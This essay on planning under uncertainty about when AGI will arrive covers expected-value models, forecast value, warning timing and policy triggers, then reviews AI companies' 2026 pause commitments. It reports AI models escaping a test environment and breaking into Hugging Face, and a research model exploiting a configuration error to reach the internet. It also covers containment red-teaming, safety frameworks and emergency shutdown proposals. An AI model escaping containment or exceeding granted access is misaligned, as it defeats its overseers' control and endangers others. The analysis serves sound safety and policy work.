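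Evidence that AGI is near can make a new plan look attractive, but it also suggests there is less time to make up for the work lost in switching. Suppose a career change means losing a year's output but makes every later year 20% more productive, and a year's work counts only if it ends before AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't already, the change loses an expected 0.9 years of output and gains 1.62. If the chance is 20%, it loses 0.8 and gains 0.64. The change is worthwhile only if the yearly chance is below about 17%.

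### What information is worth

A planner who could learn for certain whether AGI will be early would always pick the right plan. With a 35% chance of early AGI, that planner's expected value would be 0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 12 = 11.3, which is 3.5 more than the slow plan's, so no forecast can be worth more than 3.5.

Most forecasts are worth far less. News that can only move the planner's probability to 20% or 40% is worth nothing, because the slow plan is better at both. A study that would move it to either 20% or 60% is worth 1.05, before subtracting any loss from switching plans, because the planner would switch at 60%. The 60% result has a 37.5% chance, so the expected value with the study is 0.375 × 7.6 + 0.625 × 9.6 = 8.85, compared with 7.8 without it.

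The same study could change the choice only of people who start between about 22% and 63%, so it wouldn't help many others decide. Someone who starts at 10% would reach only 24% after the more alarming result, and someone who starts at 70% would still be at 52% after the more reassuring one.

### Whether more forecasting still changes decisions

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think people worried about AI spend far too much time discussing dates. They would ask for the same pause whether AGI was three years away or fifteen. They also think the discussion leads people to abandon projects that would do the most good around 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with a worse project. People who switch in this way treat the median date as a deadline, although a project can do good before it is complete and AGI has an even chance of arriving after the median.

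Defenders of forecasting agree that people plan too much around a single median date, but argue that several large decisions still depend on when AGI is likely to arrive. These include whether to attend graduate school, when philanthropists should spend their money, which American administration to try to persuade, and how much to study today's AI systems. Also, many officials haven't decided whether to take AGI seriously, so well-supported forecasts can still influence them.

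The two sides mostly have different planners in mind. Information about dates is worth a lot to Levin's student, whose choice depends on a narrow margin, but it is worth nothing to someone campaigning for a pause if the campaign is the best plan at every value of p. A published forecast can also serve many people at once, so a study that uses 10 points is worth doing if ten planners each gain 1.05 points from it. The campaigners' complaint is strongest against following every small revision. A planner can avoid this by writing down, before reading a forecast, which result would change the plan.

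### When a warning would come too late

Waiting for better information helps only if the information arrives in time to act on it. If the fast plan takes two years and reliable warning comes one year before AGI, the planner has to start before the warning, based on probabilities.

Let q be the chance, if AGI is early, that a reliable warning comes soon enough for the fast plan to work. Someone who starts with the slow plan and switches when warned can expect 10pq + 12(1 − p), ignoring switching costs and false alarms. Starting the fast plan immediately is better when:

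p > 8 / (18 − 10q)

| Chance of warning in time (q) | Start the fast plan now if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 44% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 100% | Never |

A planner can raise q by shortening the fast plan's lead time, for example by drafting an emergency law in advance. But if no warning is likely to be convincing, q is close to zero and there is little reason to wait.

### Whether an alarm will sound

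Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that no widely recognized warning will come before AGI. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but only 10% responded when two actors in the room pretended not to care. Yudkowsky attributed the difference to people's fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving is no longer embarrassing.

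He expected people to be able to dispute any sign of AGI, as they can dispute whether smoke means fire. Even the people building a technology can misjudge how close it is. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Impressive results are also ambiguous, because the first seemingly hard task that a machine masters is often easier than people had thought. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned something about AI and also learned that chess needs less general intelligence than they had supposed.

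In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that some security experts had expected policymakers to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", and asks whether this incident was it.

Some people did react. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes an open letter in which over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Shakeel Hashim, editor of the publication Transformer, thought the letter's main purpose was to create common knowledge that companies might be willing to slow down if the others did. That reading is very close to Yudkowsky's account of an alarm. Members of Congress introduced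 two bills, one of which would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model in an emergency.

But people didn't agree on what had happened. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that many readers dismissed the attack as marketing or software following instructions. Lawfare accepted that the breach was real but argued that OpenAI had used it to advertise the power of its models. When reporters in Washington asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether the attack had come up in his meetings, he answered "not really", according to TheZvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post by someone the attack did persuade, says society is still "mostly not waking up".

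Yudkowsky's central prediction has therefore held up so far, though it is easily met because there is almost nothing everyone agrees on. His more pessimistic claim, that institutions which ignore a distant danger will also mishandle the next sign of it, has held up less well, because some companies and legislators changed course while others were still arguing. His argument matters more for plans that depend on cooperation, since a government seeking a treaty needs others to agree that AGI is near, while a researcher choosing a project does not.

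The attack was also weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes a warning shot, such as an AI trying to escape from a laboratory, from a fire alarm, which is a sign that AGI is close. A warning shot can still justify switching plans if it changes what a plan can achieve. Suppose the attack makes legislators more willing to listen, which raises the fast plan's value under early arrival from 10 to 16. The threshold for choosing that plan falls from 44% to 33%, so a new planner who puts the probability of early arrival at 35% should now choose it, even though their forecast hasn't changed.

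### Keeping options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when its future value was uncertain. They showed that because development is permanent but can be postponed, the chance of learning more is a reason to wait, even for someone indifferent to risk. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that makes an irreversible investment gives up the option to wait, and should count the value of that option as part of the investment's cost.

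The two-plan example shows how much the option to switch plans can be worth. Suppose the planner who gives early AGI a 35% chance can redesign the slow plan so that its staff could move to the fast plan after the study, which will change that estimate to 20% or 60%. The flexible version is worth 11 instead of 12 if AGI is late. Without the study, its expected value would be 7.15, less than the original plan's 7.8. With the study, its expected value is 0.375 × 7.6 + 0.625 × 8.8 = 8.35. The redesign would be worthwhile as long as the flexible plan's value if AGI is late stayed above 9.9.

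Planners can misuse this argument to justify waiting. The wild land in Arrow and Fisher's example can still be developed later, but a fifteen-year plan may be impossible to finish in time if it starts five years late, so starting its first stage can keep the option open.

Delaney's claim that moving from short-horizon to long-horizon work is easier than the reverse has the same weakness. Suppose someone begins with the fast plan and moves to the slow one if AGI turns out to be late. Let d be the share of the slow plan's 12 points that survives the late start. Beginning with the fast plan is better when:

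p / (1 − p) > 1.2 × (1 − d) / (1 − q)

If there is a 20% chance of timely warning and the slow plan keeps 80% of its value when started late, the planner should begin with the fast plan whenever p is above 23%. Delaney's advice therefore holds easily when p is 35%. But a movement that grows by 20% a year will be only 40% as large at any later date if it starts five years late. Setting d to 0.4 raises the threshold to 47%, so a planner with p at 35% should begin with the slow plan. Delaney makes an exception for such work, which includes much of what people do to prepare for late arrival, such as training researchers and building institutions. A group can avoid part of the problem by keeping a few people on the slow work throughout.

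### Choosing triggers

Marjolijn Haasnoot and other Dutch water researchers developed a method called adaptive policy pathways for decisions such as how high to build flood defences. Planners map out several sequences of actions and estimate the conditions under which each action will stop being good enough. They monitor those conditions so they can move to the next action before that happens. A government could use the method for AI by starting with voluntary standards and drafting a testing law, then passing the law when a chosen measure reaches a set level.

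That level is a trigger, an observation chosen in advance that prompts a change of plan. It has to come early enough for the next action to take effect. If the measure doubles at a steady pace, then:

trigger level = critical level / 2^(lead time / doubling time)

Suppose a government wants a law in force before AI reaches an 80% time horizon of one working year (2,000 hours), which Kokotajlo required for the Automated Coder.

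| Lead time | Trigger if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Trigger if it doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1,000 hours | 794 hours |
| 12 months | 250 hours | 125 hours |
| 24 months | 31 hours | 8 hours |

The trigger for a law that takes two years can seem absurdly early, since AI would still be far from the critical level. A small change in the doubling time also moves the trigger by a factor of four. METR can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks, so all but one of these triggers could pass unnoticed. The government needs a different measure or a fixed date for starting work.

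A trigger should also be strong enough to change the decision. If switching plans carries a penalty of 2, a study that could raise the planner's probability to 60% could justify leaving the slow plan, but one that could raise it only to 50% could not. The planner should write down who will check the measure, what they will then do, and what would reverse the change.

People also put off acting when a trigger arrives. Yudkowsky noticed that donors who planned to give "next year" often had the same plan a year later. He advised anyone who intends to work on alignment later to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they can, then publish it. One reader of his essay pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because they practiced fire drills at school. A ministry could likewise rehearse its emergency measures.

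### How AI companies' triggers worked in 2026

AI companies have promised to stop or slow development under certain conditions. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old trigger failed because obeying it had become too great a disadvantage while rivals continued. There is a serious argument for the change, since Astral Codex Ten estimates that removing any one company would slow AI by less than 10%. But a company that drops a promise when it becomes a disadvantage also makes its next promise less believable.

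OpenAI's trigger for halting development was unclear. In its 2025 safety framework, the company promised to "halt further development" of a model with Critical capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. For cybersecurity, Critical meant that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. After the July attack, Platformer thought OpenAI's models seemed to meet this definition, but the company didn't answer when asked. Because the attack was a single break-in, people could dispute whether it showed that the models could exploit "many" systems.

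Altman said that OpenAI paused training after the attack, though he didn't say which models the pause covered. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason for caution by reporting early evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might be Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company was by then rewriting the framework and adding monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. A company can have good reasons to revise a rule written before anyone had seen such a model, but if it does so just as it approaches the limit, outsiders can't easily tell whether the change is an improvement or an excuse.

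OpenAI's next pause had a clearer beginning and end. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found several previously unknown flaws. The company fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a separate review, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that neither group had verified OpenAI's repairs.

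Both of these pauses followed a failure. Pausing only after a failure is tolerable when the failure is limited and people can repair the damage, but a plan for preventing a takeover has to take effect before one begins. By November OpenAI had added checks that don't depend on an incident. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release.

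Anthropic also changed its plan without an incident prompting it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that on 30 November the company announced it had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and would extend the delay if its safety work hadn't progressed enough. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date and that Anthropic alone decides when to resume. It accepts that something was delayed, because the company had told investors so in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. This is evidence of a delay, but it doesn't show what would end it.

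A shared trigger would reduce the disadvantage of stopping alone. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on a limit to their models' capabilities and on what they must demonstrate before exceeding it. One measure he suggested is how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains that companies test on different data and that training after the first stage can make a model more capable without changing its prediction score. A company could therefore stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous, so Pachocki wants to combine several measures.

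According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei wants legal thresholds because he thinks only a law can make every company comply. Under his proposals, government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models, and a regulator could block the release of any that were too dangerous. This would take the decision away from the company that would lose money by delaying.
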